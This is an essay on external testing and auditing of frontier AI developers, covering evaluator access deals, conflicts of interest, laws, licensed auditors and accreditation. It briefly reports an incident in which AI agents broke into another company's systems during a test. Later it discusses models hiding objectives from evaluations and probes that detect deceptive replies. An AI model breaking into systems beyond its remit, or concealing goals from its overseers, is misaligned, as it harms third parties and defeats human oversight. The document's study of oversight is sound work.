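Demand for deeper access grew after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound, because a test of the version customers will get doesn't cover earlier versions the developer already uses internally.

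In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which improve on those of the summer pilot. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

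Information from OpenAI employees is harder for Apollo to publish, because Apollo needs either a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

The assessors have less access than an employee would. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She adds that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for such evaluations exist yet.

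The approved list seriously restricts an audit of how OpenAI ran its tests. If the team discarded a bad run, one engineer may be the only source for that fact, and an auditor can't ask for that engineer by name without already knowing who was involved.

Anthropic offered METR better terms in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. These terms apply only to METR. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

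Evaluators also need enough time with the access they are given. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that researchers had six days on site in total for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which was separate from their pilot. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered clearly less reliable than human researchers.

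### Money, time and personal ties

An evaluator whose contract gives it full control over its report can still have reasons to be lenient. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture's reviewers may well be honest, but a harsh report could cost their employer far more than the review fee.

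Non-profits also have ties to AI companies. METR takes no payment from them for its work, but it gets access to their products without paying for all the computing power. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some METR staff also have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and METR works in a building that hosts some of those employees.

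A strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy for the safety of complex systems, told NPR that experts have probably crossed paths with the people they assess during their careers. It is more practical to disclose ties and bar only the most serious ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and want someone other than the audited company to pay auditors at AAL-3.

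### What laws and pledges require

The EU has the most detailed rules on how to carry out an evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. Signatories commit to three things that matter here:

- **Rigour:** Their evaluations must have internal and external validity, and others must be able to reproduce them.
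- **Elicitation:** They must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what the model can do, and match the effort that realistic misusers would make.
- **External evaluators:** They must have qualified independent evaluators test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find suitable evaluators despite an early search.

These commitments cover both whether a company tests its model and how well it does so. But the external evaluators run their own tests, and the Code doesn't require them to check the company's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models by demanding information, evaluating a model itself and imposing fines. It can therefore check whether a company applied its methods properly, but no outsider is required to check each evaluation.

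NPR reported in the autumn that no law required third-party evaluations. Illinois SB 315 provides for third-party audits of AI developers, but that duty is somewhat different because an auditor may examine a company's procedures without testing its models. Under such a law, the scope of the audit determines whether anyone has to check that the company applied its test methods properly to the system in question. An auditor who only confirms that the company ran the tests in its safety plan could find it fully compliant even if it had tested the wrong version of a model.

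OpenAI supports two California bills on AI auditing. It describes SB 813 as covering the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 as setting standards for AI auditors. Better auditors would make it easier to find mistakes in how evaluation methods are applied, but rules about who may audit don't by themselves require anyone to check a particular test.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reports. A company could keep this pledge by having an outsider review its written policies, without anyone rerunning a test or reading a transcript. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Those agreements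 go further than a review of policies, but OpenAI negotiated the details itself.

### The dispute over licensed private auditors

Some proposals would have governments license private organisations to check AI developers. The non-profit Fathom, led by Andrew Freedman, supports one version, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic support another. As Scholl summarises the idea in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organisations. Developers choose one of them to certify their work and in return get some protection from liability. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the 2026 version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal as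 one in which governments would make such checks mandatory.

The main argument for private auditors is that governments would struggle to hire enough experts and to rewrite detailed rules whenever the technology changes. Brundage and colleagues add that public reports can't replace auditors, because companies have good reasons to keep some safety details secret and outsiders need expert help to interpret the rest. Competing auditors might also develop better tests than a single agency would.

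Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks they would compete to be lenient instead. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government certification, but penalties for bad ratings came many years later and never threatened their survival, while strictness lost them customers at once.

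Scholl also points out that accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. That is less than the estimated price of one AAL-2 audit, so a similar fine would hardly deter an AI auditor. Some customers might prefer lightly checked AI systems, since they would bear only part of any harm the systems caused.

Brundage and colleagues had already proposed safeguards against this problem, including standard terms of engagement that keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees accounting firms in the US. These measures would help, but governments might hesitate to use the toughest penalties. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and AI auditing could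 become equally concentrated.

Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests, but a regulator could keep that competition by giving more assignments to auditors who find more planted faults, while still choosing at random which company each one audits. This would encourage auditors to find faults quickly without giving them a reason to please a particular developer.

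The comparison with rating agencies is also weaker when auditors check how tests were run than when they judge whether a model is safe. A mistaken judgment that a model is safe may take years to surface, but a second auditor can find within weeks that the first overlooked missing transcripts or a wrong model version. A regulator that rechecked a random tenth of audits could penalise careless work soon enough to affect the auditor's business. Private auditors therefore seem a reasonable way to check whether developers ran their tests correctly, provided someone rechecks the auditors. Scholl's warning applies more strongly to a certificate that simply declares a model safe.

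### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compare the access that laws and other rules seem to assume with the access outsiders really get. They use a scale of five levels: observing behaviour, reading documents, partial access to a model's internals, full access to them, and access embedded in the state. For each set of rules, they define the audit gap as:

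audit gap = the interval from V to A

A is the access level implicit in the accepted evidence, and V is the level independent verifiers can currently get. The rating is green if V is at least as high as A. If V is lower, the rating is amber when outsiders could close the gap through carefully controlled access, and red when they can't close it with widely available tools.

The full list has 21 entries, but not all are laws in force. Four are included for comparison, among them a vetoed California bill and companies' voluntary safety frameworks. Of the seven cases Seth and Sankarapu discuss in detail, only Singapore's AI Verify is partly green. California's SB 53 is red, and the other five, including the EU's AI Act, are amber. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's focus on catastrophic risks but replaced its third-party safety checks with disclosure and incident reports.

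These ratings depend a lot on judgment. Seth and Sankarapu list the same accepted evidence, behaviour and documents, for SB 53 and the EU rules, yet rate one red and the other amber. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. Their measure of current access uses agreements from 2024 and 2025 and leaves out one-off arrangements, so it doesn't reflect METR's new access at Anthropic. The list is useful for identifying where claims may exceed the evidence, but not for measuring the gap precisely.

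Their main argument doesn't depend on the ratings. If a model hides an objective during a test, its outputs can look exactly like those of a model without that objective, and more transcripts of the same kind won't distinguish the two. This limit would remain even if every evaluator applied the method perfectly. To check only whether the evaluator used the right model, settings and grader, an auditor needs the logs, code and deployment records, which developers could provide now.

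Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model when evaluating claims about hidden objectives. One method uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If only one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, however, about nine in ten flags will be false alarms. A developer might also train a model in a way that lets it pass the probe without making it honest.

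They therefore want an independent verifier to reproduce three kinds of internal evidence in a secure enclave and publish the outcome even if the reproduction fails. Guaranteed publication would have strengthened both of METR's engagements at OpenAI. But the full procedure isn't yet practical for the largest models.

### Accreditation and the AI Evaluator Forum

Laws that require audits will achieve little if there are too few competent auditors. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June has a related problem, because its requirements, including third-party audits, depend on prerequisites that the proposal doesn't state. In established fields, accreditation supplies one of these prerequisites. For example, an outside body can confirm that a food laboratory meets ISO/IEC 17025.

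AI auditing has no comparable system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of whole AI systems and found that more than half of the documents don't specify who the auditor should be. More than 66 percent of the audits were concepts or proposals. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. Separate endorsements make sense because a team that is good at biology tests may know little about hacking.

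The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It includes questions about access, time and conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily.

SecureBio's disclosure for OpenAI's Astra model shows how the AEF-1 standard can help readers. NPR reports that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five days, and SecureBio got four after reducing the scope of its work. Readers who know this will give less weight to any failure to find a problem. But the standard didn't get SecureBio more time, and evaluators fill in the answers themselves. AEF-1 is therefore a disclosure standard rather than a form of accreditation, which would require someone to test evaluators' competence.

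A formal standard can fail if it is too easy to satisfy. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined audits of the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA. The audit standard is meant to establish which kinds of samples a laboratory can safely use the software on. On a permissive reading, every audit complied with the standard's requirements, but there were gaps between the audits and the standard's goals at each of the five stages examined.

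An accreditation body for AI evaluators could avoid part of this problem by not only checking applicants' paperwork but also testing whether they can find planted faults, and publishing their detection rates. It would have to change the faults regularly, or applicants would learn to look only for the ones used in earlier tests.
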